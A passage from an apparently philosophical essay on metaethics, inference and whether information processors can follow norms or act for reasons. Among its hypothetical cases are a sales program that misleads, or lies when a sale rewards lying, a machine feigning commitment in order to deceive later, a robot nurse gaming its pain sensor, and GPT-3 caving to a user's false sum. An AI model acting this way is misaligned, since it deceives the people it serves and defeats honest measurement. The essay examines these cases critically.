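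Now suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Whether killing would then be right depends on how we read "right":

```
Two-place:  right(act, person) = what that person's computation
                                 says about the act
One-place:  right(act)         = what our actual computation
                                 says about the act
```

On the two-place reading, killing becomes right for you when the pill takes effect, but on Yudkowsky's one-place reading it stays wrong, because "our actual computation" refers to the one we have now, even when we describe a situation in which we would have a different one. In the same way, if everybody used the word "seven" for the number eight, the sentence "Seven is even" would be true, but seven would still be odd.

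This avoids the kind of relativism in which approving of something makes it right. Slavery was wrong even when most people approved of it, and it would still be wrong if a pill made us approve of it again.

Critics think that another kind of relativism remains. Suppose some people are born with the desires that the pill produces. Their word "right" refers to their own computation, so "Killing is right" is true when they say it, even though "Killing is wrong" is true when we say it. Allan Crossman objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that one computation is more correct than another only by the standards of one of them. Ord agreed, and said that philosophers commonly call such a position moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Fixing the reference of a word doesn't remove the problem, because anyone can do it. The Pebblesorters, for example, can also say that 91 would be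 incorrect even if a pill made them love it.

Yudkowsky accepts that he can't offer a morality for all possible minds, and doubts that we should want one. He argues that even if a great light in the sky told us that pain was better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to obey. He is right about that, but a realist is looking for moral truths rather than orders. We also use our brains to decide whether to accept a proof that 91 isn't prime, but the number's factors don't depend on our decision.

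### Do Bob and Sally disagree?

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes an objection from Richard Chappell. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob's word "wrong" refers to what Bob's computation condemns, then what he says is true as long as his computation condemns abortion. Sally can accept that it does without contradicting herself, because she is only talking about her own computation. But they obviously disagree, so Chappell concludes that Yudkowsky's theory isn't about morality.

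Yudkowsky replies that Bob could be wrong about what his own computation says, in several ways:

- He may falsely believe that foetuses are aware of the outside world.
- He may be confused about consciousness, and therefore about what makes something a person.
- He may have decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't affect his judgment, without noticing that it still does.
- He may think that the word of God determines what is right, when there is no God.

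Yudkowsky also thinks that Bob and Sally, who are both human, probably have very similar computations, so they can argue about abortion as two people might argue about 19 × 103. He accepts that if their computations did differ on abortion, they wouldn't really disagree, and would both be mistaken in thinking they did. An AI that makes paperclips and one that makes pencils do different things without disagreeing about anything. He advises us not to say this about other people just because we don't like their arguments. He also complains that Chappell treats the existence of moral disagreement as beyond question, when nobody has yet explained what it is.

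This reply covers many real disputes, since people who argue about abortion do argue about foetuses, persons and the will of God. But Chappell's objection is strongest when neither side has anything left to find out. Suppose two traders argue for years about how hard jade is. One has only handled jadeite, and the other only nephrite, a softer mineral also called jade. When they learn this, they will stop arguing, because each was right about his own stone. It is hard to believe that Bob and Sally would stop if a neuroscientist told them that their computations differed, because Bob would still think that Sally was wrong to keep the clinic open.

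Baker mentions two well-known cases in which two sides plainly use a moral word for different things. He thinks the cases bring out something unusual about normative words. In R. M. Hare's case, from 1952, a missionary meets cannibals whose word for "good" applies to people who collect a lot of scalps. The missionary and the cannibals seem to disagree about who is good, not just to use a word differently. In Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's case, from 1991, people on Earth use "right" for whatever has the best consequences, and people on Moral Twin Earth use it for whatever follows certain rules. Most of us think that they disagree too. If people on Moral Twin Earth used "water" for a different liquid, we would just say that their word meant something else.

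Yudkowsky could reply that we have these intuitions because we are used to arguing with other humans, who share most of our computation. Expressivists would say that the missionary and the cannibals disagree because they have conflicting attitudes, whatever their words refer to. This explains the disagreement, but it suggests Yudkowsky was wrong to look for it in what "right" refers to. So the intuitions count against his theory, though someone who finds it attractive for other reasons might reasonably accept it anyway.

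### What Bob means by "water"

A later post, *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, criticises attempts to explain "should" by what somebody would decide in ideal conditions. Suppose an AI is trying to work out what Bob means by "water". Bob sometimes gets confused, so the AI gives him all the time, intelligence and other help he wants before he answers. It may then be true that a substance is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide in these conditions that it was water.

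But this can't be what "water" means. If Bob used it as his test, he would have to ask what he would decide, which would require asking what he would decide about what he would decide, and so on forever. When he says that something is water, he is talking about the liquid in front of him, not his own mind. Wei Dai adds in a comment that we might find the trillionth digit of pi by working out what people would say after enough reflection, but the question would still be about pi.

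Yudkowsky can accept this, since he rejected Ord's summary for much the same reason. On his view, "right" is about lives, happiness and freedom, not about anyone's decisions. The post also objects that this reply would give "should" a very long definition, containing everything humans value, and it suggests that we should be suspicious when a simple word needs one.

Length alone doesn't seem to be a problem. We use the word "face" without difficulty, even though a program that recognises faces may need millions of numbers. A more serious objection is that, on this view, people with different values would only be using different definitions, when really they disagree about what is important. We can ignore a disagreement about whether a mask counts as a face, but not one about whether the pain of animals counts morally.

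### Which idealisation?

Yudkowsky has to identify rightness with an idealised version of what goes on in Bob's brain, because what actually goes on there includes Bob's mistakes. There may be many such idealised versions. Ord raised this problem by asking whether a person whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change, or was wrong at one of the two times.

The same problem arose with the broken adder, which we could describe as adding badly or as computing XOR. Bob's brain combines compassion, habit and the effects of his upbringing. We can treat the upbringing as interfering with his moral computation or as part of it. Yudkowsky treats it as interference because Bob thinks it shouldn't count. But this opinion is another process in Bob's brain, and we need a reason to give it priority over the rest.

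Now suppose Mira hasn't decided whether it is wrong to eat animals. If she visits a slaughterhouse and then reads some philosophy, she will become a vegetarian and regard the arguments for eating meat as excuses. If she reads the philosophy first, she will decide that animals lose little by dying, and will regard her later horror at the slaughterhouse as squeamishness. Either way, she ends up with the same true information, and no further argument will change her mind. Her present state of mind therefore doesn't have a single output until we choose the order of her experiences.

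We could choose the order without considering Mira's values, perhaps by giving her all the information alphabetically. This would produce a definite answer, but she could fairly ask why the alphabet should settle what she ought to eat. We could consult her present standards instead. She may think, for example, that first-hand experience should count for more than argument. But she may have no view about this, or one she would give up if she thought about it longer. If we ask what standards she would have after thinking longer, we face the same problem again, because the vegetarian Mira and the meat-eating Mira each approve of the order that produced her.

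So if the result is supposed to tell Mira what she ought to do, the choice of idealisation seems to be normative. We want a procedure that improves her judgment rather than merely changing it. We rule out brainwashing, even though it would reliably change her judgment, because it is a bad way to acquire values.

Yudkowsky would expect this, since he thinks that what counts as a good argument is itself part of the moral computation. He says we have to use our morality to examine our morality, just as we use reason to examine reason, because if we threw out all our standards we would know no more than a rock. This is sensible advice for Mira, but it means that we need moral standards to decide which computation "right" refers to, so we can't explain all our standards by pointing to that computation. And if Mira's standards don't favour either order, there may be no fact about which conclusion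 is right for her. Yudkowsky seems to allow for this, since he relies on extrapolating her values only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

### Moral functionalism

We might do better to start from what people share instead of from one person's brain. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit do this in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995). Moral functionalism defines moral words by their places in a shared theory, in three steps:

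1. Collect the commonplaces of ordinary morality. Some connect moral words with plain descriptions ("Torturing people for fun is wrong"). Others connect moral words with each other ("If you have a right to something, others have a duty not to take it") or with motivation ("People who think they ought to help are usually inclined to").
2. Suppose that people go on criticising and improving these commonplaces until they settle on a theory. Jackson calls this mature folk morality.
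3. Replace the moral words in the mature theory with variables, and see which properties make the theory true.

In symbols:

```
Mature theory:   T(right, fair, good, ...)
With variables:  T(x, y, z, ...)
Rightness:       the x that, together with some y, z, ...,
                 makes T(x, y, z, ...) true
```

David Lewis, who developed this method of defining terms, compared it to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z did it together and describes how they were connected with each other and the victim, so we know what X did before we know who X is.

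Like Yudkowsky, Jackson and Pettit allow that everyone could be wrong about something now, and that we can discover our mistakes by reflection. But on their view, Bob and Sally can mean the same thing by "wrong" even if their brains work differently, because they share the commonplaces and take part in the same debate. If the mature theory permits abortion and Bob never changes his mind, he is mistaken. This is a better answer to Chappell than Yudkowsky's, at least for people in the same community.

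Appealing to mature folk morality doesn't help with the missionary and the cannibals, whose moral theories might still differ once they mature. Jackson thought that ordinary morality includes the expectation that we would all agree in the end. He accepted that if we would not agree, different groups mean different things by their moral words.

Moral functionalists also have to explain what makes a theory mature rather than just later. A government could produce a stable moral theory by jailing everyone who questioned it, but we wouldn't call that theory mature. To mature, a theory has to be improved by good arguments, so functionalists have to say which arguments are good. Jackson could answer that our standards for arguing are among the commonplaces, so they mature along with the rest. But then two theories could each be mature by its own standards, just as each Mira approved of her own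 education.

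## Storing a norm and being guided by it

Jackson could include our standards for arguing in his list of commonplaces, but having a list of standards isn't enough to argue well. Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, made this point in 1895 in a short dialogue about a proof.

### A notebook full of premises

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid. The premises are that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to make it accept Z.

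Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant that (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then asks it to grant that (D) if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later he is still writing down premises of this kind, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

A small program can get stuck in the same way. Let p be "It rained last night" and q be "The streets are wet". The program stores two sentences:

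```
p
if p then q
```

If the program can only save sentences and print them out, it will never add q. We might try to help by storing the missing rule as a third sentence, "if p, and if p then q, then q". The program can now print three sentences, but it still doesn't add q. It needs an interpreter, a part that does something with the sentences:

```
whenever the store contains X and "if X then Y", add Y
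```

Logicians call this rule modus ponens. The interpreter adds q to the original two sentences and does not use the third. Saving the text of the interpreter's own rule in the store would just add another sentence to print.

Programmers store instructions as data, which another program reads and carries out. Something must carry out that program's instructions too, and the series ends in hardware that changes state without reading anything. When both digits in the adder's right-hand column are 1, the carry wire goes high without any part of the circuit looking up a rule about carrying.

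So at some point a norm has to operate as a transition, a step that the system takes, rather than as a premise. Once modus ponens operates this way, the program can use any number of stored conditionals, including ones about what it ought to do. Without such transitions, a system could store every truth of logic and conclude nothing. When we assumed that the fully informed processor derives what follows from its facts, we therefore gave it an ability in addition to its information.

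### Obeying like a stone

A falling stone speeds up as the law of gravity describes, but the law doesn't guide it. The interpreter's circuits also go from state to state according to physical laws. So the fact that a system goes from p and "if p then q" to q doesn't establish that it is following a norm of reasoning.

People also make transitions between thoughts that aren't inferences. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes a habitual depressive who regularly thinks "I am having so much fun" and then "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

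Boghossian thinks the depressive isn't inferring, because he doesn't *take* his enjoyment to support the thought about suffering. Under what Boghossian calls the Taking Condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. The lack of actual support can't explain why the depressive isn't inferring, since people often reason badly by drawing conclusions that their premises don't support.

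The condition would explain why a mathematician should worry if we show that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist often needn't. The mathematician took her premises to guarantee her conclusion, but the scientist may have taken his only to make it probable. The condition would also explain why an ordinary person can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but someone without a proof can't see that it does, and so can't take the axioms to support it.

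We could still imagine a creature wired to go straight from the axioms to the theorem. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that engineers could wire in any transition, because a wired-in transition doesn't need the thinker's approval. His main reason for insisting on approval is that we hold people responsible for reasoning badly, but not for thoughts that pop into their heads or for the features of human vision that make two equal lines look unequal.

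On this view, our interpreter doesn't infer that the streets are wet. It adds q because we built it to, and it would have added "not q" if we had written the rule differently.

### What is it to take a premise as support?

Giving the interpreter a belief that p and "if p then q" support q doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the program already had a sentence to much the same effect and it didn't help. Boghossian agrees that the belief can't be a further premise, because that would start Carroll's regress. If it stays in the background instead, we have to say how a background belief differs from a premise. The natural answer is that the thinker doesn't base her conclusion on the background belief, but this assumes the notion of basing that we wanted to explain.

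Such beliefs may also be too sophisticated for some reasoners. In one of Boghossian's examples, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is surely reasoning, but he is a child and may have no concept of a premise.

Boghossian accepts that if Luke would mention the bicycle when asked why he drew his conclusion, that would be good evidence of his reason. But he denies that it could *make* the bicycle Luke's reason, since a reason must have influenced Luke when he drew the conclusion.

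A more promising idea is that taking is part of following a rule. Someone whose policy is to answer every email at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. But it is hard to say how the policy guides her. She seems to have to infer, from the policy and the fact that this is an email, that she should answer it now. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always requires another inference, nobody can ever begin to infer.

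Boghossian doesn't think dispositions can solve this problem. Besides Kripke's worry that they are finite, he objects that the rules we follow should explain our dispositions, and a disposition can't explain itself. He also considers unconscious processing, which might take us from premises to conclusions automatically. Much of our thinking may work this way, but he says it leaves out reasoning in which we are aware, or could become aware, of why we move from one belief to another. He concludes that we should accept rule-following as a basic notion that we can't analyse, and that reasoning may be as hard as consciousness to fit into a naturalistic view of the world.

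If he is right, a description of a system's processing won't explain what its reasoning consists in. But this is as true of brains as of circuits, so it doesn't help us tell which systems reason.

Other philosophers think the Taking Condition causes the problem. Wright (2012) argues that we should drop it, partly by comparing inference with rational action. Broome (2012) sets it aside and defends an account of reasoning as rule-following. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* allows that reasoners may have to treat their premises as if they supported the conclusion, but only in the trivial sense that they infer the conclusion from those premises. Without the condition, reasoners don't need a prior belief that their premises support the conclusion, but we still need to know what is different about the depressive.

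*The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* keeps the idea that reasoners represent their premises as supporting their conclusions, but holds that they do so in drawing the conclusion, not beforehand. In concluding that Drew is behind the hedge, Luke represents the bicycle as evidence and thereby commits himself to the connection. Similarly, someone who says "I promise" makes a commitment rather than reporting one she has already made. On this account, the regress can't start, because the reasoner doesn't have to represent the support before inferring.

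This account also suggests a way to recognise the commitment. If we tell Luke that Drew leaves his bicycle by that tree every day, Luke has to defend his conclusion or withdraw it. The depressive can agree that his enjoyment is no evidence of suffering, since he never claimed that it was. Hlobil makes a related point in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014). Saying "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference" is somehow self-defeating, and he thinks that an account of inference should explain why, whether or not the account satisfies the Taking Condition. Our interpreter could store the sentence "The inference to q is a bad one" and still go on adding q.

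### Pettit's robot

The interpreter can't do anything with a criticism of its own steps. In a 2007 passage that Boghossian quotes, Philip Pettit holds that reasoning requires the ability to question such steps. He describes a robot that conforms to norms of rationality. For example, it might believe that a box is on a certain shelf, see that the shelf is empty, and drop the old belief. Its beliefs stay consistent, but Pettit concludes that the robot can't reason, because it can't ask whether two of its beliefs are consistent and consider the question out of a desire to get it right.

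Programs that check sentences for consistency already exist, so we could give the robot one. This wouldn't satisfy Pettit if the check were automatic. The robot would have to be able to start a check because something seemed doubtful, and change its beliefs as a result. Even then it couldn't check every step in its reasoning, because the checker takes steps of its own, and checking those would require another checker. So a reasoner must be able to take some steps without first asking whether they are sound.

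People seem to be like this. Luke just looks at the bicycle and draws his conclusion, though he might think again if someone challenged him. Boghossian says that full rationality requires a self-aware process of reasoning, without blind spots, to check the conclusions that simply come to us. If this means that every step needs a separate check, nobody could be fully rational. The demand is more reasonable if it means that we could check any step, and a machine might meet it too.

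### Three ways to build in "Do not deceive"

Suppose a car dealer uses a program to answer buyers' questions, and its designers want it not to deceive anyone. They might store the sentence "Do not deceive" in the program, put a fixed constraint on the messages it can send, or train it until it is disposed to answer honestly. In each case, they are trying to prevent it from making false statements.

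A buyer mentions that an app shortens the messages she receives. It cut the program's last answer, "Yes, if you replace the battery", to "Yes". She asks whether the car has ever been in an accident. The program drafts the reply "No accidents since 2021, but earlier records are missing". The reply is true, but she will probably read "No accidents".

The stored sentence covers this case because it is about deception, not just false statements. But it has no effect unless the program works out that the draft would deceive her and then transitions to a different answer. Otherwise, the sentence is as useless as the entries in the Tortoise's notebook. A program that can carry out these steps can apply the norm to a case nobody thought of.

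A fixed constraint might block any message that contradicts the dealer's records. The program doesn't have to reason about deception, and a clever customer can't persuade it to drop the constraint. But the constraint lets the draft through, because it's true. It might also block an honest warning such as "The seller says there was one owner, but there were three", because part of the message contradicts the records. In both cases the constraint would work as designed, but it enforces only the designers' approximation of the norm.

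The designers could produce a learned disposition by having people rate thousands of answers for honesty and adjusting the program to get better ratings. The program might then put the warning about missing records first, because it had learned from similar cases what misleads people. Or it might send the draft unchanged, because answers like that had always received high ratings. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, reports Millière's criticism that such training produces only "shallow alignment", in which systems learn to refuse certain requests and repeat safe phrases, but not to reason about conflicts between norms. Attackers can therefore get around the training with requests that make honesty conflict with harmlessness.

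Even so, a learned disposition, unlike a stone's fall, is connected with a norm. Wilfrid Sellars called behaviour pattern-governed if it conforms to a norm and also results from it, as Jim O'Shea explains in the *Proceedings of the Graduate Philosophy Conference on Normativity* (Achourioti, Andrade and Staudacher, 2009). For example, a child may learn to call red things "red" because adults who accept that norm correct her, long before she can state it. Similarly, the program tends to answer honestly because the people who rated its answers cared about honesty. So its good behaviour is no coincidence, but this doesn't show that the program accepts the norm.

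Designers can combine these methods. In Constitutional AI, which Fleig-Goldstein also mentions, a model is trained to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, so the stored sentence helps to shape the disposition. But the model must still detect when an answer would deceive someone, and adding principles won't necessarily help it do so.

### Deciding what is relevant

Whether a message is deceptive can depend on almost anything, such as whether an app shortens it, what the buyer already knows, or whether both people are joking. The designers could add a rule for such apps, but it would need an exception for buyers who also read the full message on a laptop, and the program would need a way to determine when to check for such exceptions.

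This is a case of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem, or the relevance problem. When you move a cup of coffee, you know without thinking that the coffee will move too and that the colour of the walls won't change. A program that applies explicit rules to stored sentences has to determine which of its sentences matter. Checking them all would take far too long. If it uses rules to pick out the relevant ones, it also has to determine which of those rules are relevant.

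In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Horgan and Timmons argue that the frame problem has lessons for ethics as well as for the view that human thinking is computation over representations, following rules that a programmer could write down. If people pick out what matters without applying a complete set of such rules, they can also master morality without one. Horgan and Timmons argue that this supports the claim that no set of general principles without exceptions captures all of morality.

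The case for the further claim seems weaker. "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is a short principle with no exceptions. A utilitarian can admit that too many facts are relevant for anyone to apply it directly to every choice, and still think it is true of every choice. The frame problem gives her a reason to teach people other habits, but not to give up the principle.

The frame problem also doesn't rule out computation in general. A trained neural network doesn't have to search a list of moral rules, but it still computes, because each step is arithmetic that follows exact rules whatever the numbers stand for. Language models often pick out what matters in situations that nobody described in advance, though not reliably. The frame problem is a good reason to doubt that every moral norm could work as an explicit rule that a system looks up and applies. Some norms would have to work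 through how the system notices and weighs things.

### Keeping to a goal as one's limits change

If a norm can work without an explicit rule, we need another way to tell whether a system is committed to it. Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test based on resource-rational strategies that doesn't require us to find beliefs or intentions inside the system. A resource-rational strategy is the best strategy available to a system with given constraints for achieving a given goal in a given environment. A constraint is any fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as a small memory or a lack of food.

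A chess program that can look only five moves ahead may do best with a crude rule of thumb. If we then let it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps using the same rule, it may no longer be doing the best it can. A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal if it stays resource-rational when we change its constraints. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal, though he doesn't offer it as an analysis of what "commitment" means.

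We could test the dealer's program by cutting off its access to the records. If it had only a habit of giving confident answers, it would keep giving them, and some would be guesses. If it were committed to not deceiving anyone, it would tell buyers that it couldn't check, and would start checking again once it regained access.

On this account, commitments vary in strength. One vegan will eat meat if she is very hungry and there is nothing else, another only if she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if everything that defeats it would also defeat the other, but not the other way round. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, neither commitment is stronger.

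The account can also distinguish weakness of will from a norm with an exception. Suppose two people eat meat on the island, but only one thinks it is wrong. A drug that strengthened resolve might make her stop, but it would make no difference to the other person, who is already doing what his norm allows.

Fleig-Goldstein applies the test to two older language models. GPT-3 would often answer that 3 plus 3 is 6, then apologise and agree with a user who insisted that it was 7. GPT-4 stuck to 6. He takes this as a sign of a genuine but limited commitment to norms of rationality, because the model stopped deferring to the user when doing so would have led to a false answer. But a fixed disposition to repeat familiar sums would have produced the same reply. To tell the difference, we would have to use harder sums and more varied pressure, and see whether the model found new ways to get the sums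 right.

Passing the test doesn't show why a system keeps to a goal. On this account, a machine that recycles only to win people's trust and deceive them later is still committed to recycling, as a means to its larger goal. The dealer's program might likewise pass every honesty test we gave it and still lie when a sale made lying worthwhile. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that we can't be sure how a commitment will hold up in untested circumstances, and says the same is true of other people.

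He also accepts that the test is easy to pass. A stream takes a new route downhill when something blocks its path, so it might count as having a very weak commitment to reaching the bottom. He sees no harm in this, because human commitments are so much stronger and have such different goals. But if a stream can pass, the test doesn't distinguish being guided by a norm from falling under gravity, as a stone does. The stream's route is more complicated than the stone's, but gravity and the shape of the ground explain it completely.

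Addiction is a more serious problem for the account. Fleig-Goldstein starts from Akeel Bilgrami's idea that if you are committed to something, you are prepared to criticise yourself for failing at it. He also says that potential addicts aren't committed to using drugs just because they are disposed to become users. But someone who is already addicted may be very resourceful in getting the drug as her money runs out and her health gets worse. This resourcefulness seems to be a meta-reflective capacity, so the account implies that she is committed to taking the drug. Yet she may think she ought to stop, and she wouldn't criticise herself if she failed to get the drug.

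Fleig-Goldstein could reply that she has two conflicting commitments, since he allows that a system can be committed to any end. But then she can be committed to taking the drug without thinking that she ought to take it, so being committed in this sense isn't the same as accepting a norm. Unlike Pettit's robot, she can ask whether she should go on as she is, but she keeps taking the drug even though her answer is no.

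## Could a pure information processor respond to reasons?

An addict who thinks she ought to stop has noticed a reason, but it doesn't affect what she does. Something can also do exactly what the reasons favour without noticing them.

Suppose that Nadia is in pain after an operation, which is a reason to give her a painkiller. She might get it from any of these:

- a timer that releases a dose at eight every morning
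- a pump that releases a dose when its sensors indicate pain, and holds it back when her breathing slows
- a nurse who gives her a dose because she is in pain

The timer *conforms* to the reasons this morning, because it does what they favour. The pump *tracks* them, because what it does varies as they vary. The nurse *acts for* a reason, because Nadia's pain is the consideration she acts on. Tracking a reason isn't enough for acting for it. A greedy nurse might track Nadia's pain just as closely because the hospital pays a bonus for contented patients, but her motivating reason would be the bonus.

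A processor can conform to reasons, and the pump suggests that it can track some of them. It is harder to say when tracking a reason amounts to recognising it, or whether a processor could ever act for a reason.

### A test for tracking

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a well-known test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), where they wanted to explain when people are morally responsible. They look at the mechanism that produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming urge. We imagine the same mechanism at work in other situations, where there is sufficient reason to do something else, and ask two things about it:

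- Is it *receptive*? It must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that other people can understand, and some of these reasons must be moral ones.
- Is it *reactive*? In at least one of these situations, it must lead the agent to act differently because of the reason.

Someone who would skip a concert if the ticket cost £200 but go if it cost £500 fails the first condition, because nobody could make sense of the pattern. The second condition is much easier to meet. Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, which lets them hold weak-willed people responsible.

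Alfred Mele objected by describing a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. It seems wrong to conclude from this that he could also have gone next door for his daughter's wedding. The addict may be like him, since she would presumably put the drug down to escape a fire. So a system that responds well to reasons should show a regular pattern in what it does as well as in what it recognises.

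Sekatskaya (2026) claims in *Against Coercion* that current reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering, have "weak reasons-responsiveness". In Fischer and Ravizza's sense, this requires only one possible situation in which the agent has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. If Sekatskaya uses the term the same way, the claim is plausible but modest.

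A lookup table is a harder case for the test. Suppose a program decides whether to give a patient a painkiller using twenty yes-or-no facts about her, including whether she is allergic to the drug. The program is a table with a row for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts, and each row contains either "dose" or "no dose". If experts filled in every row correctly, the program passes the test as judged by its outputs, because it gives the right answer for every patient and would have given the right answer if the facts had been different.

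But the program doesn't use the allergy as a reason. The patient is allergic in 524,288 of the table's rows, and nothing in the program connects those rows. If a typing error changed the verdict in one of them, the allergy would no longer count against the drug in that row but would still count against it in the others. The experts recognised the reasons when they filled in the table, and the program only looks up their verdicts.

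A program could instead model the patient's situation, with a single internal state that represents her allergy and counts against giving the drug, whatever the other facts are. If a manufacturer makes a version that is safe for allergic patients, a programmer can change one connection instead of checking half a million rows in the table. A good model could also handle something outside the table's twenty facts, such as Nadia's wish to be clear-headed when her son visits, by relating it to what it already represents about her wishes.

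So the regular pattern used in the test has a source inside the modelling program. But representing the allergy isn't enough, because the fully informed processor represented it too, along with everything else. In the modelling program, the state that represents the allergy also influences the decision in a particular direction.

### The case for computation

This suggests a simple argument that computation is enough. To recognise a reason is to be in a state that carries information about a consideration and pushes decisions for or against an act. To weigh reasons is to combine these pushes, and to act accordingly is to let the result determine what one does. A computer with sensors and a means of acting can do all of this.

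A computer could be sensitive to pain even if computation is by definition sensitive only to the form of a system's states. Each nerve cell in the nurse's brain is sensitive only to chemicals and voltages, and none detects Nadia's pain as such. The cells detect it together because their activity varies with her pain in the right way, and a computer's states could too. This variation depends on more than the program. If we fed the pump's program random numbers, it would run just as before without responding to anyone. The argument is therefore about information processors that have suitable connections with the world.

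In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) defends the closely related claim that a being could be a moral agent without phenomenal consciousness, that is, even if there were nothing it is like to be that being. She considers four capacities that moral agents need: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. If she is right, computers can't be ruled out as moral agents just because they lack consciousness, which is one of the most common objections. But an unconscious being need not be a computer, so her claim doesn't by itself show that a computer could be a moral agent.

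Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler thinks that these needn't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is no feeling of believing it. An opponent could point out that Kaitlyn is conscious in other ways. A banknote in a dark drawer is money even when nobody is thinking about it, but there would be no money if there were no people. Perhaps unfelt beliefs can likewise exist only in creatures that feel something. Semler's better argument is that the main theories of belief define it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, without mentioning consciousness. Someone who insists that belief requires consciousness has to show that these theories are all incomplete.

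The concept of pain is an obvious difficulty for a being that has never felt pain. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept, which draws on what pain is like, from the third-person concept that we apply to others. A being without the first-person concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do.

Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares such a being with a blind woman who has a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp how colours are connected with moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even learn why from neuroscience. He adds that it would be odd to deny that she has the concept of red. Semler seems right about the concept. But nobody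 can learn from neuroscience that pain is bad in the way they can learn that blue is calming, so Semler's being would need some other source for that belief, such as its designers.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into the abilities to notice morally relevant features, treat them as reasons, and adjust one's decisions to them. For example, suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count her injury against the short route, and be able to choose differently because of it. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another, since a person may know that pain counts against an act but be bad at reading faces. Semler thinks none of them requires feelings. She says that an unconscious agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do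 what is right, and therefore helps.

For moral understanding, she uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. If you understand why it is wrong to give Nadia a drug she has refused, you can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in your own words, and draw the conclusion yourself from the relevant facts. You can also do this in a similar case, such as when a patient refuses a blood transfusion. These are abilities to reason, and a computer could plausibly have them. But someone could have them all and still give Nadia the drug, so understanding a reason doesn't guarantee acting for it.

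### Feeling the pull

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they aren't sentient. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that works and behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz thinks that beings that don't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. An algorithm's "values" would only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Moral agents have to "feel the pull" of reasons, in a phrase that Semler quotes.

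Semler replies that people often decide without feeling any pull, or against their feelings. She doesn't think we would call someone unresponsive to reasons if we learned that feelings had played no part in a long series of their careful and flexible moral decisions. Feelings can also make people respond worse to reasons, as when fear or frustration leads soldiers to behave badly.

These examples show that we don't need feelings every time we act for a reason, but Véliz can answer that the calm decision-maker learned what suffering is by suffering. A nurse might lose all feeling after a brain injury and continue to look after people in pain. It would be harsh to say that she can no longer act for the reason that they are in pain. A robot could have the same information, stored and used in the same way, including false "memories" of pain. It would never have felt anything, but it would have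 whatever her past feelings still contribute to her decisions. If she can act for reasons, it is hard to see why the robot can't, unless having really suffered matters in itself.

Véliz could say that the injured nurse only behaves like someone who values things. Feeling would then be part of valuing something, as well as a source of information about what matters. No test of what a system can do would settle whether this is true, because the robot and the nurse would both pass.

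### Giving a damn

John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and thought that understanding even a simple story takes someone whose own life and self-image are at stake. His complaint also applies to acting for reasons. The greedy nurse tracks Nadia's pain, but that pain isn't her reason for acting, because she doesn't care about Nadia. If a computer cares about nothing, it can't act for any reason, however well it tracks the facts.

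This seems a more serious objection than Véliz's, because it explains what is missing without relying on claims about inner feelings. The reply is that caring may consist in how a system is disposed to act. Someone who cares about Nadia keeps an eye on her, tries something else if the first drug doesn't work, and isn't satisfied if a treatment only appears to succeed. Suppose a robot nurse could bring its pain reading down to zero by unplugging the sensor. Doing so would show that it was after the reading, but if it left the sensor alone because Nadia would still be in pain, its concern would at least be directed at the right thing.

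A defender of Haugeland may say that the robot still has nothing to lose, and a being that can't fare well or badly does lack interests of its own. But the father ran into the burning house because he cared about his daughter, not because of what he himself stood to lose. So caring about others may not require having something at stake oneself, though all the clear examples we know of are creatures that do have something at stake.

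The objection rules out some processors, including the fully informed one, which by stipulation had no ends or concerns and so couldn't act for any reason, even if reasons applied to it. But being a pure information processor doesn't by itself rule out having concerns, if concerns are dispositions of this kind.

### A place in the game

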